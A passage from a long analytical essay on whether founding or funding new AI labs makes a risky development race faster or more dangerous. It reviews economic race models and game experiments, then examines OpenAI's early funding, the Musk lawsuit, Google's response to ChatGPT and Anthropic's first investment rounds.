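In this model, too, the newcomer brings its own capability. If it instead takes people from the existing teams, the effect on safety depends heavily on which team loses them. If the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.6 and enmity is 1, the winner's safety is 0.3. A newcomer that takes 0.2 from the leader and stays in third place cuts both the lead and safety to 0.1. If it takes the same amount from the second team, both rise to 0.5. A lab founded by people who leave the leading lab could therefore make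 the race more dangerous even if it never becomes a serious contender.

### More labs with their own computers

More recent models try to describe AI labs specifically. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety and divides the rest between capabilities research and serving customers. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. But faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at one lab would destroy every lab's prospects.

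A lab will slow down by a month only if this reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction the lab's hurdle. With N labs, it is:

**hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab minds waiting. κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets r at 0.25% and κ at 7.5% a month. With that κ, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

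Gan proves that the hurdle always rises with the number of labs. It rises because each lab accounts for a smaller fraction of the industry's danger, and so has less reason to hold back, and because each lab has one more rival from which it could take the prize. The value of π falls as labs are added, but not by enough to reverse this. If slowing down also reduces danger more when labs are going faster, a higher hurdle means each lab does at least as much research as before.

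| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If all the labs followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

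Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that three labs will put half their computing power into research, so the resulting numbers are not forecasts. The result that hurdles rise with the number of labs holds more generally, but higher hurdles do not always lead to faster research. For instance, if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs settle on 50%.

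The response is also surprisingly large. When a third lab enters, the hurdle rises by about two-thirds and research more than quadruples. The third lab could have a quite different effect in a version of the model where the danger is harder to reduce or the prize is smaller.

Gan assumes that each lab brings its own computers, so a third lab increases the industry's total by half. But every lab follows the same path at the same pace, so three identical labs get there no sooner than two unless they change how they use their computers. The whole reduction in the time to first arrival, from 27.7 to 18 months, is therefore a response to competition. In the patent-race formula, by contrast, each lab is a separate chance of success, so an extra lab shortens the wait even if no lab responds to the added competition.

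Gan's formula for arrival dates also gives a rough idea of what would happen if the third lab took its computers from the other two. Each lab would have two-thirds as many as before. If they still used 11% for research, the period would lengthen from 27.7 to about 30.5 months, but if they raised that share to 50%, it would last about 20 months. The response to competition would outweigh the loss from dividing the computers. The estimate is rough because labs with fewer computers would probably not choose exactly 50%, and because it depends on the very large response in the original figures.

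Gan's main version also assumes that adding a lab does not change the industry's total danger if all the labs go at the same speed, so each lab accounts for a smaller part of it. It may be more realistic to assume that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, however many others there are. Gan's formula for this case gives hurdles of about 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A fourth lab would then make the others slightly less eager to race, because each has a smaller chance of the prize. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because there is one more lab where something could go wrong.

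Some funders may hope to reduce the danger by founding a more careful lab. In Gan's three-lab race, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when every lab puts 50% into research. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. But a lab that does so little research has practically left the race. If each lab carries a fixed amount of danger, the others behave almost exactly as they would if it did not exist. A careful lab that stays in the race reduces the danger less. If it puts 10% into research, the others put in 46%, and the probability of catastrophe is 68%.

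If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, and Gan's labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. This result does not cover a single newcomer that publishes while its rivals keep their work secret.

### More labs that share the same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the opposite case, in which more firms share an industry's fixed pool of resources. Each firm chooses how much to spend on speed and how much on safety. They find that splitting the pool among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of disaster once someone succeeds. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda said in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

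In the fixed-pool model, the extra speed comes from moving resources out of safety. The patent-race example assumed that labs kept using their resources in the same way, so dividing the same people and computers among more labs left the wait at 5 years. Suppose that labs with rates of 0.067 used 75% of their resources for speed and 25% for safety. If their rates rose in proportion to the resources used for speed, reaching 0.08 would require increasing that share by a fifth, to 90%. The share for safety would fall to 10%, so the industry would give up 60% of its safety work to gain the 10 months in the earlier example.

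For someone who thinks AI is dangerous, a newcomer that only divides existing resources could therefore be worse than it looks. One that brings new resources may speed up research more, but it could also pay for its own safety work and need not reduce anyone else's.

In the fixed-pool model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI. Above it, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway, because they would suffer from a rival's disaster even if they stayed out. When there are few firms, according to UChicago Harris, more resources may make development safer because firms can spend on both speed and safety. Above the critical number, the effect reverses. Enlarging an existing lab in a small field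 could therefore reduce the risk, while founding another lab increases it.

They also find that a cautious public project can help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. This is more favourable to careful newcomers than Gan's results, partly because rivals respond differently to restraint. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can credibly promise to go slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize, and they may speed up if it is small. A private lab whose investors want a return would also find it harder than a public project to convince its rivals that it will stay cautious.

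Models disagree about whether more competitors mean more danger. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) concludes that the danger arises once there are two competitors and that additional ones make the players less reckless. This is probably because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize and so less reason to risk disaster for it, as in Gan's version with a fixed danger for each lab. If this is right, the danger begins when a second lab is founded, and adding a third may reduce it. But in Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines how much recklessness the others can sustain, so a funder would still have to consider whether the newcomer will be more reckless than every existing competitor.

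Real labs draw partly on a fixed pool of resources and partly on fresh ones, and the mix changes with time. In a given year the supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers is limited, so a new lab gets most of its share by outbidding others. Over several years, higher prices encourage manufacturers to make more chips and students to enter the field. New money may therefore divide existing resources at first and add to them later. A lab adds resources sooner if it hires researchers from outside AI or buys computers that would have stood idle. The last term of the formula for a funder's effect, what a lab's staff and computers would have done elsewhere, thus depends on how far ahead one looks.

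### When two firms can slow down together

In most of these models, firms choose their effort once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but when the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

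Suppose the firms are level and racing at full speed would make their profits grow by 10% a year. The safety threshold rises half as fast as they can go, so keeping to it gives them 5% growth without any danger. If racing carries a constant annual risk of more than about 5%, both firms do better by keeping to the threshold. In general, the risk above which this holds is about equal to the profit growth they give up by going slowly.

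The firms may still race, because one that gets ahead takes profits from the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low levels of risk, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. At high levels, slowing down is stable and racing is not. In between, both are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The firms can slow down without a formal agreement because each can see that the other will respond if it speeds up.

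The model has only two firms, so it cannot show whether a third would end their restraint, but it suggests that a newcomer would be most disruptive if it worked in secret. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, because one can build a larger lead before the other reacts. A newcomer far behind need not add danger while it catches up, because the danger depends on the most capable firm. When the two firms can sustain restraint, the one behind races to catch up, while the one ahead can pause once it has gone as far above the threshold as it wants.

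This model is somewhat encouraging for funders who support a lab for its safety research, because faster progress in safety makes restraint possible in more circumstances. But when danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, two firms may still race if the risk is low enough, even when safety advances almost as quickly as the firms can advance.

### People and language models in a simulated race

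People may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

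The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on which group the researchers had assigned the pair to.

The researchers had announced two main tests in advance, and neither showed the expected effect. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe play. Players took more risks when the maximum was 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

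The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In one analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The link was weaker in the kind of analysis they had planned, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

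The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe development, is weaker still. In one analysis, the odds of unsafe play were about a third higher for each step a player was behind, but only when both players had just played safely. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in the four other analyses that included the players' positions. Players who had just played unsafely against a safe opponent were slightly more likely to play unsafely again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns do not show cause and effect.

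If the copying is real, a single newcomer could make its rivals more or less careful, depending on how careful it is. The experiment did not test the effect of a newcomer, because there were always two players. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the race models are mostly about disasters that harm everyone.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, came closer by having language models play the same kind of race in groups of two to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating their expected earnings, and harmless changes in wording could affect their choices. Pham and colleagues present the results as exploratory.

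Their game also adds some resources with each extra player and divides others. The new player moves forward as quickly as the rest and slows nobody down, but all the players share a fixed income each round. When everyone plays safely, each player earns 1 point a round with two players, a third of a point with three and nothing with four. Adding a competitor therefore also lowers everyone's income, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more competition from the effect of lower income.

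## OpenAI: its early money and Google's response

OpenAI's founders wanted to add a competitor to a race they thought Google was winning. One of them, Elon Musk, later sued the others, and the lawsuit brought out emails, notes and testimony about where the money came from, when it ran short and who else might have paid. Google's reaction is also unusually easy to date, because the company changed its plans within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

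### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Their exchange is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages. Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab trying to build AGI, in 2014, and Tom's Hardware considers DeepMind's success a likely reason for OpenAI's founding. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" unless it hired the best people in the world.

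Altman argued in his email that if somebody will build AGI regardless, a new lab changes only who gets there first. He did not address there the possibility that Google might move faster, or take less care, once it had a competitor. Someone warned Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, but that warning was about publishing research openly. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, replied that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI.

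The competition started before OpenAI had done any research. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He suggested raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote two months later that OpenAI had first offered the founding team $175,000 each and had added $100,000 the day after the launch. DeepMind's plan is hearsay, but the pay rise is documented and is a very small example of a knock-on effect.

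Brockman's email also listed the researchers' other jobs and offers, which came from Google, DeepMind, Facebook and Apple. One candidate, Ian Goodfellow, was earning $165,000 a year at Google plus $600,000 in shares. At the start, then, OpenAI mostly recruited researchers who would have worked on AI anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a fixed pool of resources fits this stage better than the models in which a newcomer brings its own.

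### The pledge and the payments

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and its founders announced $1 billion in commitments from donors including Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed the larger figure and promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

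The donors gave far less than the $1 billion announced. OpenAI (2024) said it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. According to TechStory, tax filings show $133.2 million through 2021, about 13% of the amount announced. Most of that came before OpenAI set up its for-profit business in 2019. YC Research, one of the donors named in 2015, gave nothing. The founders had said at the time, though, that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years.

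People still disagree about who broke this promise. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI's for-profit business, said that Musk had committed a billion dollars and then "reneged because he wanted to be in control" (Fortune, 2026). Semafor, like the announcement, describes the billion as a pledge by the whole group. But Musk had privately promised to cover any shortfall, which would have left him paying most of it.

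Musk testified that he gave OpenAI roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the total at about $44 million. In a February 2016 email listed in The Tech Emails Files, Altman had asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, so Musk gave about two-thirds of what Altman requested.

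That makes Musk's share 29% to 33% of all donations, but his share in the early years was much larger. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from November 2017, in which Musk complains that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that many of the people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. If Musk's $38 million was 70% of the total at that point, donations came to about $54 million, of which everyone else had given about $16 million. Most of the other donors' money came later. The 70% figure is therefore more relevant to whether OpenAI would have got started.

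Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes large grants to reduce risks from AI among other causes, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, to be paid over three years. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion pledged, which a funder could call marginal, but 23% of the $133.2 million that donors actually paid. A funder who judged it by OpenAI's announcement would therefore have understated its share of the lab's money more than sevenfold. One year's instalment of $10 million would have covered about a fifth of the nonprofit's 2018 expenses, which Fortune (2026) gives as $51 million.

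Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that part of the purpose was a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, so that the foundation could help with its governance. OpenAI's need for cash was not the main reason. Karnofsky thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He also guessed that, without OpenAI, another company would have been doing similar things with less interest in the risks. This applies the replacement argument to the lab instead of the money, and it needs its own evidence. Even if another company would have appeared, when it appeared would matter a great deal.

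The pledge may have had an effect beyond the money actually paid. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract the best researchers. A researcher leaving Google for a new nonprofit had to believe that it could keep paying salaries, and a billionaire's promise to cover any shortfall is good reassurance. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's theory, doubt about later funding rounds keeps investors away. Musk's promise also removed that doubt until he withdrew it. Nobody knows how many of the first recruits would have refused if the announcement had said $100 million.

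Not all the early support was in cash. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms from Microsoft under which OpenAI would get $60 million of computing for $10 million, plus a say in what Microsoft installed. The $50 million discount, measured at list prices, was worth more than everything Musk gave.

### The shortfall of 2017 and Microsoft's billion

At first the founders thought they mainly needed people. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of computers, though worth having, mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. OpenAI was training programs to play the video game Dota 2, and engineers had learned to make hundreds of processors work on one experiment. He told Musk that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI (2024) released these emails in December 2024.

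In July 2017 Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000. He put the cost at up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. He estimated that the research group Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs. He expected OpenAI's hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and thought AGI might require up to $10 billion in hardware. A nonprofit that relied on donations from a few rich people was unlikely to raise that much, and the founders began to discuss a for-profit company.

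Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. When Sutskever and Brockman objected in September, he said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay with the nonprofit. Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. Altman later testified that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, slightly less than it spent that year.

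Brockman's notes from November 2017 make OpenAI seem in less danger of closing. He estimated that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." OpenAI needed money to keep paying its staff, but the founders apparently did not think a bigger donation that autumn would have sped up the research.

Musk's later donations turned out to be replaceable, though other donors replaced them late and only in part. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced a larger contribution from Hoffman and new ones from several people, including Jaan Tallinn, an investor who later said he wanted to displace careless money. The major donors of 2018 also included Good Ventures (the foundation that pays for Open Philanthropy's grants), Amazon's cloud business, and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

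It does not follow that his first donations were. By 2018 OpenAI had beaten leading professionals at one-against-one Dota, and Brockman hoped that further results would put fundraising in a "totally diff world". Donors who came forward in 2018 had results to look at, as did the investors who backed Oscilla Power after seeing what a government grant had paid for. Some of the donors named in 2015 had still not paid two years later.

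OpenAI was in no danger of closing when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so the question is whether it needed the money to compete. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money to pay its bills for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk replied that without a dramatic change, its chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions a year immediately.

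They could both be right. OpenAI could have continued for years as a respected research nonprofit on donations of $50 million a year, but it could hardly have kept training models at the frontier. Microsoft's $1 billion was 7.5 times the total of all the donations. In 2020 OpenAI used a cluster provided by Microsoft to train GPT-3, the model that first made it the leader in language models. The 2019 round is therefore existence funding, although OpenAI was more than three years old and had money in the bank.

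It is unclear whether someone else could have supplied the money. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to had a "very large appetite for investments", and a smaller one for donations. OpenAI had not yet created a company in which they could invest, so their interest was untested. Musk had offered an immediate budget of $1 billion if OpenAI became part of Tesla, his car company. The sum was right, but the terms were very different, and OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. If enough of them had gone anyway, Google would still have had a new competitor, so a funder who cares about the race between AI labs should not dismiss the offer. The other candidates were a few very large companies. Google was an unlikely one because it would have been financing its own rival.

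| Money | Amount | What it decided | Could others have replaced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's donations to 2017 | About $38–44 million | Probably whether OpenAI could start on the planned scale | Doubtful at first, since other named donors were slow to pay |
| Open Philanthropy's grant, from 2017 | $30 million | Mostly size, but it mattered more once Musk stopped paying | Probably in part |
| All donations in 2018 | Just under $50 million | Whether OpenAI could keep its staff | Each donor perhaps, the whole group probably not |
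| Microsoft's investment, 2019 | $1 billion | Whether OpenAI could stay at the frontier | By a few large companies, probably on different terms |

The judgements in the last two columns are inferences from a handful of emails and notes. OpenAI published most of these documents to defend itself against Musk, and it had an interest in making his financial contribution look small.

### What the lawsuit tested

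Musk had the opposite interest. He claimed in court that he was the biggest early funder, that his name gave OpenAI instant credibility and that he recruited top scientists, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI’s attempt to exclude Musk’s damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026). At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on how much money he had given, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk comes close to claiming that he provided existence funding, as well as other help.

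An email that Sutskever and Brockman sent in September 2017 gives this some support. They told Musk that the nonprofit had succeeded because both he and Altman were in it, and that they would give up shares and personal control to keep working with him. They had reason to be polite because they were in the middle of a hard negotiation. But the email was hardly flattery, since they also told him plainly that they feared he would end up with absolute control over AGI.

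Musk argued in his legal complaint that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity and had enriched themselves by turning it into a business. But to ask for money, he needed to say how much of OpenAI's value came from him, so he hired the economist C. Paul Wazzan to work it out.

Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines* explains how Wazzan calculated the figures. He started with the value of OpenAI's for-profit business, took the nonprofit's share, and attributed 50% to 75% of that share to Musk. At a reported value of $500 billion, the nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion. Half of that is $65 billion, close to the bottom of Wazzan's range for OpenAI, which iAfrica gives as $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion. The top of the range is more than 75% of $130 billion, so he must have valued the stake more highly there. He added between $13.3 billion and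 $25.1 billion for Microsoft's gains, and Musk asked for $79 billion to $134 billion in all, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reported.

AI-Radar's *Musk vs. OpenAI* lists four things that went into the 50% to 75% figure: Musk's share of the money before he left in 2018, the stake under discussion for him in 2017, his stake in his own later lab, xAI, and his contributions of time and reputation. None of the four shows what would have happened without him. If five other billionaires had been ready to give $38 million in 2016, Musk would still have provided 70% of the early cash, but his money would have made no difference. The stake discussed in 2017 is a better clue because it reflects what he thought he could get in a bargain, but the other founders refused his terms.

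OpenAI's lawyers objected that Wazzan had given no weight to the other founders, the scientists who built ChatGPT, or Microsoft. Asked about this, he testified, "I don't need to know all the other people," according to Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI*. This is a good objection to a claim about Musk's share of the value, since shares should not add up to more than 100%. It would be a weaker objection to a claim that Musk was indispensable, because several people can each be indispensable to the same lab, like the five investors in the earlier example.

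In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Wazzan had explained his estimate adequately. She was deciding whether his method was reliable enough for a court to hear, and wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with him.

No court tested the estimate. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that supplied expert witnesses for OpenAI,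 says the verdict halted the part of the trial about remedies, in which a Stanford finance professor was to rebut Wazzan's figures.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). In the summer, International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as one he had vowed to file. The appeal that had reached a higher court by then was xAI's, in a separate trade secrets case. Even a successful appeal might not settle whether Musk's money was decisive, because a court can decide whether someone broke a promise to a donor without asking who else would have donated.

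### Whether the people mattered more than the money

Some people who follow OpenAI closely think this focus on money is misplaced. In an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, one commenter argued that the grant had a tiny effect on AI progress compared with the work of staff who came to OpenAI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He guessed that these staff had brought AI timelines forward by 6 months to 3 years, and thought the grant was not the reason most of them worked there.

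This is one person's guess, made without a calculation, and he said it was higher than those of most people he talked to. Even its low end is longer than the 120 days in the invented example of a founding cheque. The guess is hard to assess without knowing where those people would have gone instead. If they had taken jobs at Google, much of the speed-up would have happened there, perhaps later and with less publicity. If they had stayed in academic research or worked on safety with few computers, most of the speed-up might not have happened.

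In the same discussion, two participants disagreed about whether more attention to safety would justify a small speed-up. The commenter considered a grant that made the whole race 0.001% faster and made OpenAI 5% more focused on aligning AI with human intentions. He thought this would be an excellent trade, but added that the real speed-up was probably much larger. Another participant thought that a speed-up of 0.1% might do more harm than the 5% would do good, though he was very unsure. If AGI were ten years away, 0.001% would be less than an hour and 0.1% would be about four days. Nobody has measured the speed-up or the change in focus, and whether such a grant does more good than harm depends on both.

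Money and people are hard to separate in a lab. OpenAI raised its founders' pay to keep DeepMind from hiring them, and Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that pay was almost the only reason people left OpenAI. By then researchers also wanted computers. A lab with 600 GPUs would have struggled to keep anyone who believed Sutskever's argument that progress depended on the size of experiments. It seems that people mattered more in 2016 and that money became harder to do without from 2017 on.

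Some funders also helped with recruiting. Musk offered to call any recruit who was wavering, and on launch day he wanted to know whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Kerr and colleagues' study of angel investors suggests that such help can matter even when the money is easy to replace. Another donor might have matched Musk's $38 million but been unable to persuade Google's researchers to leave.

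### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, apparently in somewhat of a hurry because its managers expected Anthropic to release a competing chatbot. Google's public response took a little over a year.

| Date | Days after launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | 21 | The New York Times reports that Google's management has declared a "code red" and moved teams to AI products |
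| 20 January 2023 | 51 | The same newspaper reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have joined meetings about the response |
| 6 February 2023 | 68 | Google announces its own chatbot, Bard |
| 21 March 2023 | 111 | Google opens Bard to the public in the US and Britain |
| 20 April 2023 | 141 | Google announces the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind |
| 10 May 2023 | 161 | Google says that the merged lab is training a new model, Gemini |
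| 6 December 2023 | 371 | Google releases the first Gemini models |

The alarm at Google and the announcement of Bard have the strongest links to ChatGPT. The New York Times described the alarm as a reaction to ChatGPT, and Google, which had kept its chatbots from the general public for more than a year, announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Bard was visibly rushed. Google's advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

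There is also some evidence that Google became less cautious, which is the kind of knock-on effect that most worries researchers who model races. The New York Times article of January 2023 described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to get faster approval from the employees who checked whether products were fair and ethical. This was a newspaper's account of a plan, so it does not establish that Google released anything more dangerous than it otherwise would have.

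The link between ChatGPT and Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain is an inference. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining the two groups would speed up progress and help build more capable systems safely. He did not say that OpenAI had forced the decision. But DeepMind had spent years seeking more independence from Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that those talks had failed. Fully merging it with its internal rival less than five months after ChatGPT's release was an abrupt change of direction. Gemini came out of the merged lab, so ChatGPT's influence on it is even less direct. Google would have trained some large model in 2023 even without ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company can tell how different that model would have been.

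Spending is even weaker evidence, because Alphabet's total capital expenditure did not surge immediately. It was about $31.5 billion in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023, and jumped to $52.5 billion only in 2024. However, cuts to office construction in 2023 may hide an earlier increase in spending on computers.

The main rival explanation is that Google hardly needed OpenAI's example, because it already had comparable models. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Google presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 and a much larger model, PaLM, in April 2022. In August 2022 it began letting a small number of people try LaMDA in a restricted app. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA. Google could not have developed such a model from nothing in ten weeks, so the main change after ChatGPT was Google's decision to release it.

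That much seems right, but the further claim that Google would soon have released a chatbot anyway is less convincing. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation. Two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left the year before, after the company declined to release their work to the public. They founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022 without prompting a code red at Google. But Anthropic had a chatbot nearly ready, and the success of any of these products could have alarmed Google in the same way. Without OpenAI, Google's release might have come a year or more later, but probably not five.

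A company can release a product much earlier without speeding up its progress by as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without OpenAI Google would have released a chatbot 12 months later than it did, but would have trained a model as good as Gemini only 2 months later. In the formula for a funder's effect, which counts days of progress towards some capability, Google's direct response would then add 2 months. The earlier release would add more only through its consequences, such as the money that investors and customers put into AI after seeing what chatbots could do. Those consequences may well have had a larger effect than anything Google did in its own labs that spring.

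An early donor was also responsible for only part of OpenAI's effect. After the 2016 donations and before Google's code red in 2022, Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI decided to concentrate on language models, and it released ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised its makers. A donor in 2016 could at most make these events more likely. But Microsoft could invest in 2019 only because donors had kept OpenAI going until then, and in the autumn of 2017 OpenAI depended on very few donors.

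## Anthropic: its first rounds and their effect on OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. Several of its first investors already feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they had to decide whether another lab would make one more or less likely. One of them has since argued publicly that other investors would have funded Anthropic otherwise. OpenAI employees have told reporters that a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot changed their plans.

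### Sorting the rounds

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other investors, according to EA Forum, included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy's grants, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, put in $500 million, or 86% of the total, for non-voting shares.

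Forbes's *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) says that Amodei raised $1.1 billion from billionaires in this early period. The two rounds total only $704 million, so the figure may include $300 million that Google invested by early 2023. The money paid for an early version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but Forbes says it was not nearly enough to train a serious competitor to ChatGPT. In May 2023 the venture firm Spark Capital led a round of $450 million.

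According to a pitch document that leaked that spring, Anthropic's next big model would cost $1 billion over 18 months. If Forbes's figures are right, Anthropic had raised about $1.55 billion since it started and had already spent some of it. That might have paid for the next model, but probably not for the one after. Anthropic got the rest from two cloud companies, $8 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google by early 2025, according to Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei*. The first part of this money was existence funding in the sense that it kept a competitor at the frontier. It was also easier to replace than the early money, because two of the richest companies in the world both wanted a stake. They had a special reason to want one, since some of the money Anthropic raised went back to its investors, as OODA Loop's *Inside the funding frenzy at Anthropic* explains.

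By the winter of 2023 investors were competing for Anthropic's shares. Semafor ran an article titled *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation*, and OODA Loop describes a legal entity that the venture firm Menlo set up to hold money from smaller investors who wanted to join. In March 2025 Anthropic raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. A venture investor interviewed by The Full Ratchet recalled meeting Amodei when Anthropic was raising money at about $4 billion and again at about $18 billion. The investor missed both chances and still regrets it.

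| Round | Amount | What it decided | Could others have replaced it? |
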